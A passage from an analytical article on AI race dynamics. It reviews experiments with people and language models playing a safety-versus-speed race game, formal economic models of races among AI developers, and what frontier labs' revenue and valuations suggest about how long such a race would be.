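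Players in the 10 per cent group were unsafe somewhat more often, a difference that is barely statistically significant in a test comparing individuals. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the summary table and the regressions agree with the numbers above. The evidence for a difference is weaker than it looks, because the researchers added the group later, after seeing how the first participants behaved. South Africans made up 67 of its 97 members, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60 per cent group and 58 of 136 in the 90 per cent group. More than a quarter of the people recruited for it ran out of time before the race began, about twice the share in the other groups combined. The test also treats the two players in a race as independent, although they influence each other. In regressions that allow for this and control for nationality, the difference between the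 groups is no longer significant.

### Rivals, first moves and falling behind

After finding so little effect of risk, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at what had happened earlier in each race. They did not preregister these analyses, so the results are better read as hypotheses for a new experiment.

The clearest pattern is that people answered a rival's unsafe choices with unsafe choices. In a regression on 2,888 decisions, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round has a coefficient of 0.83, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice (its probability divided by that of a safe one) by e^0.83, or about 2.3. A player who would otherwise have been unsafe half the time would therefore be unsafe about 70 per cent of the time. People who opened with an unsafe move were also more likely to be unsafe later. The coefficient for an unsafe opening move is 0.29, but it falls to 0.21 and is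 only marginally significant once the regression accounts for the previous round.

The estimated size of the rival's effect depends on the type of regression. In the type the researchers preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance. But the experiment matched people at random, so a pair's shared tendency to be unsafe probably came in part from the players' influence on each other. A regression that removes this tendency may also remove part of the effect.

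*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is named after a less certain result. The regression shows no effect of race position when it estimates a single effect for all situations. An effect appears only when it can differ after each combination of choices. The next table converts the coefficients from this second version into the change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each full step of a player's lead.

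| Own previous choice | Rival's previous choice | Change in odds per step of lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −7% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

After a round in which both players were safe, those who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe. The p-value is 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, and it rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out the player's first move. The effect is also modest. Being half a step behind, the gap that a single unsafe round creates, would raise a player's chance of being unsafe from 50 per cent to about 54 per cent. In the same regression, an unsafe choice by the rival would raise it from 50 to 65 per cent.

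These estimates may understate the effect of falling behind. Unsafe choices move a player forward, so people inclined to be unsafe tend to be ahead, which can hide any increase in risk-taking among those who are behind. Only an experiment that randomly assigned people to lead or trail could separate the effect of position from that of inclination.

Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to fear of falling behind, but the rules also make unsafe play attractive to a player who is losing. An unsafe choice earns 1.4 points more per round than a safe one, whatever the rival does, and the accumulated risk matters only to a player who wins or ties. A player who expects to lose can therefore play unsafe without expecting a penalty. An experiment in which losers could also suffer setbacks would show how much of the effect depends on this rule.

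These factors together leave most of the behaviour unexplained. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict the same participants' choices from both players' previous choices, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. The rival's previous choice was by far the most useful predictor. Given one unsafe and one safe decision, the program rated the unsafe one as more likely to be unsafe only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

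### The fourth strategy

Many participants opened with an unsafe move and then responded to what their rival did. None of the three basic strategies does this, so Fernández Domingos and Han added the fourth strategy mentioned earlier, which starts unsafe and then copies its rival. They call it Conditionally Antisocial Safe. A simpler name, close to the one Pham and colleagues use, is Conditionally Unsafe.

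This strategy is unsafe in every round against an Always Unsafe rival or another player of its own kind. It and a Conditionally Safe player take turns being unsafe, so it is half a step ahead after every odd-numbered round and level after every even-numbered one. Under the experiment's stopping rule, about 56 per cent of races end on an odd-numbered round, and the strategy wins all of these. The table gives the expected total payoff to the player named first.

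| Pairing | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally Safe against Conditionally Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Conditionally Unsafe against Conditionally Safe | 86.8 | 61.6 | 46.6 |
| Conditionally Safe against Conditionally Unsafe | 33.8 | 26.6 | 22.4 |
| Conditionally Unsafe against Conditionally Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, opening with an unsafe move scores much higher against either kind of rival. At 60 per cent it still scores higher, but only by 2.6 points against a Conditionally Safe rival and 0.6 against a Conditionally Unsafe one. At 90 per cent, opening safely scores higher against both. The advantage shifts to the safe opening as the maximum risk rises from about 61 to 65 per cent, so the 60 per cent group in the experiment was just below the range where the theory predicts a switch.

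Adding the fourth strategy, Conditionally Unsafe, changes the prediction especially when the risk is 60 per cent. At that risk, an Always Unsafe player would earn only 47.4 against a Conditionally Safe one, less than the 59 it could earn by being Conditionally Safe too. Conditionally Safe players would therefore be hard to exploit if there were only the original three strategies. A Conditionally Unsafe player can exploit them because it takes half as much risk as an Always Unsafe player and still often wins.

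Pham and colleagues reconstructed the evolutionary model with all four strategies. With strong selection, it predicts that 99.2 per cent of choices will be unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 98.0 per cent at 60 per cent and 1.9 per cent at 90 per cent. People's unsafe choices instead stayed level between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, where the model predicts a steep fall. If they fell at all, it was between 10 and 60 per cent, where the model predicts almost no change.

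The prediction is so extreme because the selection strength is 2. At that value, a player who sees someone earning 3 points more copies them over 99 per cent of the time. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the data better with a selection strength of 0.01 and a 5 per cent chance of switching to a random strategy. At a strength of 0.01, a player copies someone earning 50 points more only 62 per cent of the time. This version reproduces the main pattern, with slightly more unsafe play at the lowest risk level and little difference between the other two levels.

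The match is not strong evidence that people use these four strategies. If payoffs had no influence and the four strategies were equally common, half of all choices would be unsafe at every level of risk. The observed rates are 56 to 64 per cent, so a model with very weak selection would predict rates close to these even without the effect of incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted the model to each group's typical rate of unsafe play, and many other mixtures of strategies could produce the same rate.

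### Seven language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave the same two-player race to seven language models, most of them small and inexpensive. Each model played against a copy of itself, which produced 60 sequences of choices per model. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. People chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time in the same rounds.

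For five of the models, the study also gives unsafe rates over the whole race at each level of risk. The next table compares these rates with the evolutionary prediction and with the human results, which leave out the first round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
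| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly responded. None of the five came close to the predicted collapse at 90 per cent. Pham and colleagues do not regard this as a failed test of the theory, because the evolutionary model describes which strategies survive in a population over a long time, whereas a language model answers a prompt.

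Claude Opus 5 changed its behaviour abruptly as the risk rose. It was unsafe in practically every decision at the lowest risk and in practically none at the highest. Its overall unsafe rate of 33 per cent suggests that it was also almost always safe at 60 per cent, if it played as many races at each level as the other models did. This pattern earns the most for a pair of players. Two unsafe players expect 61.2 points each at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, slightly more than the 59 that two safe players expect, but only 27.2 at 60 per cent. The choices alone can't show whether the model, playing against its own copy, worked out what was best for both or simply judged 10 per cent an acceptable risk and 60 per cent too high.

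People behaved in much more varied ways than any single model. Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar sequences of choices, and it found eleven groups. All eleven included people, but two contained every sequence from Claude Opus 5 and 93 per cent of those from Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but more than half of its sequences fitted none of the groups.

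Some of this contrast comes from comparing 340 different people with one model run many times on similar prompts. One person who played 60 races might be as consistent as the model. The finding would matter most if many companies relied on the same model for such decisions, because their choices would vary less than those of independent managers.

The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's previous choice. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. A model that resembles people on average may therefore respond quite differently from them if the race changes.

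Instructions had a larger effect than the rules of the game. The researchers told some models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, ranging from very cautious to very bold. Moving from the most cautious attitude to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5-nano the increase was about 50 points, while raising the maximum setback risk from 10 to 90 per cent changed its behaviour by about 2 points.

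### Races with three to five models

GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano also raced against copies of themselves in larger groups of three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of competitors, but each figure combines only 30 races. Larger groups also had different round payoffs and longer prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition.

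GPT-5-nano showed some sign of becoming less safe when it fell behind. When the prompt didn't describe the executive, it was unsafe 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent when leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described a bold executive, the order reversed, with rates of 50 per cent in last place and 63 per cent for leaders. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because unsafe players had moved into the lead, which also complicates the human results. Position made hardly any difference to how often GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe.

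### Can a language model follow the game?

A language model can give a valid answer in every round without understanding the race. Pham and colleagues therefore tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rules and the arithmetic. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of a race only 37 per cent of the time, updated that state after a new round 22 per cent of the time, and calculated an expected payoff 17 per cent of the time.

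Changes in presentation also affected the model's choices. Its unsafe rate rose from 52 to 61 per cent when the prompt included a card listing the payoff, progress and risk of each choice, which the model could have calculated from the rules. In another test, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and placed the same game in different stories. The unsafe rate differed by up to 34 percentage points from that in a plain version. Several of the stories changed the model's behaviour, but only when P meant safe.

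Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is older and much smaller than some of the seven models in the main comparison, and the researchers did not give those seven the same test. Those models could understand the race far better. Until someone tests them, it is unclear whether a model that chose Safe was weighing the risk of a setback or reacting to the word "Safe".

### Experiments on longer and shorter games

In both studies, the average race lasted nine rounds and the prize was worth about 11 points per round. Income was at most 2.4 points per round, so these count as short races in the model. The studies tested whether players respond to risk in a short race, but not whether a longer race would make them act more safely.

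Such a test would not need thousands of rounds, because reducing the prize has almost the same effect on incentives as lengthening the race. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent and a prize of 20 instead of 100, two Conditionally Unsafe players would expect 11.2 points each, while a Conditionally Safe player facing a Conditionally Unsafe one would expect 14.2. A population of unsafe players, which is narrowly stable with the larger prize, would therefore become unstable. If people were just as unsafe with the smaller prize, that would be evidence against the model's central claim.

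The closest evidence comes from experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which have often varied the chance of another round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 studies with 2,415 participants. The table shows their estimates of the share of people who would cooperate in the first round of a typical game, given the chance of another round and the number of such games those people have already played.

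| | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% | 89.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

People cooperate more when they expect a longer game, but beginners respond only weakly. In the AI race experiment, everyone played once and nobody could see how others had fared, so the participants resemble the beginners in the first row. Their weak response to risk may therefore come from inexperience, and the predicted switch might appear after a dozen races. But if real developers will compete for supremacy only once, beginners may be the better guide to their behavior.

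The survey also tests risk dominance, the condition that decides most of the race model's results. By the fifteenth game, 63 per cent of people cooperated where cooperation was risk-dominant and 20 per cent where it was not. But Dal Bó and Fréchette found large differences within each category, and in some games where cooperation was risk-dominant most people still defected. Risk dominance is a reasonable guide to which way behaviour will change, but the change at the threshold is less complete than the race model predicts with strong selection, where almost everyone switches.

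The analogy with the race is limited because length affects the two games differently. A longer prisoner's dilemma encourages cooperation because players have more future income to lose if their partner retaliates. In the race model, retaliation deters players only slightly, and a longer race favours safety mainly because the prize is worth less per round. The prisoner's dilemma experiments show that people can take the length of a game into account, but they can't show how people weigh a large final prize against income earned along the way.

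*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) provides similar evidence for language models. Payne and Alloui-Cros entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in prisoner's dilemma tournaments against well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat. Depending on the version, the game had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, and the prompt stated this chance. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier example with sums of money, where reciprocity risk-dominates constant defection if the chance of another round exceeds 60 per cent. Theory therefore favours reciprocity when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 per cent, and defection when it is 75 per cent.

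Payne and Alloui-Cros report that the models played differently under different horizons and often mentioned the horizon when explaining their moves. Gemini, for example, once gave the 25 per cent chance that the game would end after each round as one reason for defecting. The horizon was only one influence on their play, since OpenAI's models also tended to cooperate even when this badly hurt their results, while Google's were quick to exploit cooperative opponents. The researchers ran each version of the tournament only once, with older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

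### When nobody knows how long is left

In the race model, only the average length of the race matters. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) show in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* that uncertainty about when a game will end can change behaviour even when its average length stays the same. Groups of six people had to collect 120 units from their own money before the game ended, or face a 90 per cent chance of losing whatever they had kept. Some groups knew the game would last exactly ten rounds. For others, it could end from round 8 onwards or from round 6 onwards, but still lasted ten rounds on average.

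People contributed earlier when the deadline was more uncertain. They also responded more to what others in their group had given, and contributions became less equal, with more people giving either less or more than half of their money. More than 65 per cent of the groups with a fixed deadline reached the target, and groups with the most uncertain deadline were the least likely to reach it. This difference could be due to chance, because each version had only 12 to 15 groups.

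In Fernández Domingos and colleagues' experiment, people seem to have prepared for the game to end early. An early contribution in that game protects the whole group, and there is no prize for finishing first. In a race, the same uncertainty could have the opposite effect, because a developer that thinks the race might end soon has a reason to get ahead immediately. If AI developers also prepared for an early end, they would treat a race of uncertain length as shorter than its average length, and in the race model that would make them less safe.

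### Simulation games with AI experts

The participants in these experiments had no particular knowledge of AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. At least 39 included people working, or training to work, in AI development or governance.

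Teams playing companies often told governments that safety was important while giving it little priority themselves. As they approached the most advanced AI in the game, they either kept ignoring safety until the end or tried to get governments to share the cost. In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy it the chance to delay for safety reasons, and no team did. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few sessions, and usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement.

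Falling behind had more drastic consequences here than in the experiment with people. In quite a few sessions, the losing side launched a cyber or military attack to stop the leader. The race model doesn't include such attacks, and a trailing developer can at most skip its own precautions. The sessions also ended differently from the model, with several teams often reaching the most advanced AI in the same turn.

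These observations suggest that behaviour changes as the finish approaches. The race model rules this out by giving every round the same chance of being the last. But the observations are much less reliable than experimental data. Gruetzemacher and colleagues helped design the game, ran the sessions and drew on their own recollections, with completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The game was partly meant to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules encouraged a race. The facilitators also did not compare longer and shorter versions, so they could not tell whether teams with more time would have been more careful.

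## Do other models of the race agree that the time horizon matters?

Most other models of an AI race can't directly show whether the time horizon matters, because the developers in them choose how safe to be only once. A few models include time, but it plays a different role than in Han and colleagues' model. In these models, waiting may make the technology safer, or the prospect of future dealings may help rivals keep an agreement.

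### A single choice of safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster for everyone.

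A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is low, teams differ little in capability, so cutting safety can easily decide who wins.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all teams choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own, which is worth s × e to it. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

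s × e/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(e × n),

up to the maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both reduce safety.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the best team's lead over the second best, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake only by choosing s − Δ or lower. Its expected payoff is then at most s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It therefore stays behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

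The next table gives the probability of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Disaster is least likely in every row when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

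This model does not represent the length of the race. Armstrong and colleagues note that in a race that takes some time, teams might gradually lower their safety in response to one another, but they would still reach the same equilibrium. The teams' payoffs also come only from the outcome of the race. Developers in Han and colleagues' short race likewise get almost all of their payoff from the outcome, and the number of rounds drops out of the thresholds there too.

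### How much a small advantage counts

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace this rule with one that leaves room for luck. Two states compete, and if their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 each state has an even chance of winning, whatever its score, and as m grows the rule approaches the original one. The table applies their formula to two states that don't know their own or each other's capability, with full enmity and μ = 1.

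| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.5 | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 0% |
| 3 | 82% | 12% |
| 5 | 92% | 31% |
| 10 | 99% | 42% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |

When luck helps decide the winner, a state gains little from a slightly higher score, so it has less reason to cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races, where luck matters less, are at least as dangerous for most values of the other parameters. They also find that publishing states' capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private, except in very decisive races, which include the ones Armstrong and colleagues studied. Once capabilities are published, states that are far apart compete less, while states that are close cut safety drastically. The second effect is stronger only in the very decisive races.

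Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a similar conclusion about decisiveness with a different model. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restraints on its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, but loosening them beyond some unknown level triggers a catastrophe for everyone. A player with looseness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of x^α over all players, so α plays much the same role as m.

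Only the least restrained technology affects the risk, so a player that is more cautious than a rival can loosen its restraints and improve its chances of winning without adding danger. All players therefore choose the same level of restraint in equilibrium, and the player who values victory most determines how cautious that level can be. If each of two players would lose ten times as much from a catastrophe as it would gain from victory, and risk rises in proportion to x, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is about 7 per cent with α = 3 and 42 per cent with α = 30. If α is high enough, players abandon all restraint, however little they value winning.

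### Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

Polborn finds that recklessness is worst with two competitors and falls as more join, provided no player values victory more than it fears catastrophe. In the example with α = 30, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium falls from 42 per cent with two players to about 38 per cent with five and 34 per cent with ten. Polborn's formula gives a steeper fall, to 32 and 21 per cent, but it ensures only that no player gains from a very small change in restraint. At 32 per cent, one of the five players could gain by loosening its restraints by 5 per cent, because it would then win more than half of the time instead of a fifth, so the equilibrium would not hold.

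Polborn reaches a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues because their models differ in who can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can do damage only if it wins. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each has less reason to be careful. Polborn's players can cause a catastrophe whether or not they would have won. Adding rivals therefore hardly changes the danger a player faces from its own recklessness, but it reduces the advantage the player gains from being slightly less careful.

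Polborn later worked on a model that has the opposite result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the firms put more of it into speed. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

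Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article by the University of Chicago's school of public policy, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. By the same logic, if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. In Han and colleagues' short race, by contrast, a developer that slows down loses the prize.

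In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the date of AGI depends on the firms' choices, and an early date does not always mean more danger. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. When there are few firms, they may use the extra resources to increase safety as well as speed. AGI could therefore arrive early either because firms are reckless or because they are well funded.

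### When waiting makes the technology safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which developers have a reason to wait. In each period, two states choose whether to deploy a technology or keep studying it. There are three levels of knowledge, and each state has the same chance of moving up a level in each period. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. At the second, it can deploy either the most powerful version it can build or a weaker and safer one. Many attempts fail without causing a disaster, and the race goes on. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster.

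Consider two states at the second level. If both wait until one masters the technology, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to lose e/2. Suppose one of them tries the safer version instead. With probability f the attempt ends the race, and this includes a probability d of disaster. The state then expects to lose

d + (1 − f) × e/2,

which is less than e/2 when

e × f > 2d.

This agrees with Stafford and colleagues' condition for the race to carry any risk. In one of their examples, f is 0.5 and d is 0.05, so tied states deploy too early if enmity is above 0.2.

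The condition does not include the rate at which states learn. Payoffs in this model don't depend on when the race ends, so tied states have the same incentives whether they expect to master the technology in one year or in twenty. If they also wanted to win early, they would find it easier to wait for a safe version that was close. A nearby goal would then encourage caution, whereas in Han and colleagues' model the nearby goal is the prize itself, which discourages caution.

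Making the technology less dangerous can also increase the overall risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind waits, but both use the most powerful version if they draw level. Above 20 per cent, neither deploys while one is ahead, and they use the safer version if they draw level. An improvement that cuts the risk from 21 to 19 per cent could lead states to use a version they would otherwise avoid. This effect doesn't occur in Han and colleagues' model, because its developers can't choose how powerful a product to release.

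In *The Suicide Region*, Tan also studies when to deploy. According to the standard theory of investment under uncertainty, a developer should delay when it doesn't know how a technology will turn out. To explain why the United States and China are speeding up instead, Tan uses a model in which rivals try to pre-empt each other. Waiting is worth less when a competitor may deploy first, even if everyone would learn something useful by waiting.

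### Leaders and laggards

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead lets the best team be safer, and a lead of at least e lets it be completely safe. Later work supports this for large leads. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) shows that a big enough subsidy to one developer can produce almost any level of safety, because that developer can be careful and still win. Currie (2026) finds, in the draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, that a leader with a large advantage may be able to win while choosing the socially best level of safety.

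Small leads are less reassuring. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state one level behind would win only about a quarter of the time if both waited and progress was slow, because it would have to catch up before it could get ahead. It therefore expects to lose more by waiting than a state level with its rival does. If enmity is high and its cruder technology has a fair chance of working, it deploys at once, so catching up would reduce the danger. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, it waits, and catching up would increase the danger.

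The models differ here because they make different assumptions about luck. When everyone knows all capabilities and the highest score always wins, a team that is far enough behind has nothing to gain by taking risks. Stafford and colleagues give the weaker state some chance of success with every attempt, so it may keep taking risks.

### When future rounds support cooperation

Game theory has a much older argument for why a long horizon helps in the prisoner's dilemma. Sources disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* analyses it as one, while *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues that racing to superintelligence is not always a country's dominant strategy.

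Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a probability ω of another. Each earns R per round if both cooperate and P if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns T, with T > R > P. Both follow the rule of cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. A player who always cooperates expects R/(1 − ω) in total. One who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, or T + ωP/(1 − ω). Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when

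R/(1 − ω) ≥ T + ωP/(1 − ω)

R ≥ (1 − ω)T + ωP

ω ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the earlier example with sums of money, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so ω must be at least 0.5. Tit-for-tat starts to risk-dominate constant defection at 0.6. When ω is between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation can survive once everyone practises it, but constant defection is still more likely to take over.

Impatience has the same effect as a lower chance of another round. If that chance is 0.8 and players value next round's money at 90 per cent of today's, the effective ω is 0.72. Slow detection also makes cooperation harder. If a defector can earn T for three rounds before the other player notices, ω³ has to reach 0.5, so ω must be at least about 0.79.

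This argument does not explain why long races are safer in Han and colleagues' model. Without detection, a round of the race has T = 2.4, R = 1 and P = 2. On these round payoffs alone, the formula requires ω to be at least 3.5, which is impossible because ω is a probability.

In the race model, the length of the race matters mainly because it changes the prize per round. If a race became ten times longer and its prize ten times larger, developers would behave almost exactly as before, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the extra rounds would make cooperation easier to sustain.

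Stafford and Trager (2022) apply the older argument to AI more directly in *The IAEA Solution*. They point out that a model with a single choice can't show whether the threat of renewed racing would sustain an agreement. In their model, two states build up knowledge over time, and the leader may share some discoveries if the laggard gives up the race. They compare this exchange with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that agree not to develop nuclear weapons receive civilian nuclear technology.

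Paying the laggard to stay out of the race works less well. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer race effectively, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep paying. When the rewards for winning are high, this works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. The prospect of future dealings therefore supports safety only while both states can still threaten to race.

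Stafford and Trager also object that Han and colleagues leave out strategic choice and assume that selection can remove unsafe developers. The first objection is fair, since the developers in Han and colleagues' model imitate others and never plan. The second is misleading, because selection often removes the safe developers instead when the race is short.

### Why the models agree about rivalry but not about time

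Armstrong, Stafford and Polborn, each writing with colleagues, compare what a developer loses by coming second with what it would lose in a disaster. In each model, danger rises as losing the race becomes worse relative to a disaster. The length of a race can affect safety by changing how these losses compare, even in a model that doesn't include time.

Suppose two teams each earn M from the market during a race and then compete for a prize B. The winner ends with M + B and the loser with M, while a disaster leaves both with nothing. Dividing these amounts by M + B gives Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs of 1, 1 − e and 0, with

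e = B/(B + M).

A long race therefore has the same effect as low enmity. The table uses a prize of 10,000 and a market income of 1 per round, which is what two safe developers each earn in Han and colleagues' model. It also assumes that the teams know each other's capabilities and that μ is 1.

| Rounds | Enmity e | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 42% |
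| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

With this addition, Armstrong and colleagues' model also makes long races safer, even though its teams reason ahead instead of imitating and a disaster ruins everyone. The result requires that developers earn substantial income before the finish, and that they keep it if they lose the race but not if a disaster happens. If only the prize matters, a longer race is no safer.

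The models still disagree about what a sudden breakthrough would do, because they differ in what accumulates over time. In Han and colleagues' model, a breakthrough that halves the number of steps left doubles the prize per round, which makes cutting corners more tempting for developers. In Stafford and colleagues' model, faster learning changes nothing for two tied states, because neither becomes more likely to master the technology first. A breakthrough weakens a pact that relies on future retaliation, because less time remains to punish a breach.

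## What can the model say about today's frontier AI developers?

Han and colleagues had no data on a real race when they built their model. By December 2026 the leading developers had disclosed far more about their revenue, their plans and the pace of their research. Some of this information relates to the model's parameters, but usually only loosely.

### Is the prize large compared with current income?

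In the model's terms, a race is short if the prize is much larger than everything developers will earn from the market before it ends. We can apply this test without defining a round.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, had revenue of about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that rate, they take in $108 billion a year together. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in a funding round, and Anthropic was seeking $1.4 trillion in its stock market debut. Together, those valuations equal almost 25 years of the two companies' current revenue.

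Suppose that supremacy is worth $1 trillion. If revenue stayed constant, the prize would be nearly five times the market income of a two-year race, and slightly less than that of a ten-year race. In the earlier example with a setback risk of 0.6 and a detection probability of 0.1, Always Safe was favoured only once total market income reached about nine times the prize. Reaching that total would take some 80 years at current revenue, but less than seven if revenue doubled every year. The model keeps market income constant, but OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in the past year, so whether Always Safe would be favoured depends mostly on a growth rate that the model doesn't include.

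We can't infer the size of the prize from valuations either. If investors expected one of two evenly matched companies to take the whole prize, they would value each company at half of it. They could also reach the same valuations if they expected both companies to prosper.

The companies' spending shows that they expect to earn far more later. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, and Anthropic's was $567 million. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers Anthropic profitable on other measures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), his analysis of the company's share prospectus, he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is almost 12 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

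Such spending is consistent with a short race, but it could also happen without one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that each AI model can earn more than it cost while the company loses money, because the company is already paying for a much larger successor. Future sales would justify that investment just as well as a final prize would.

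### Would there be a single winner?

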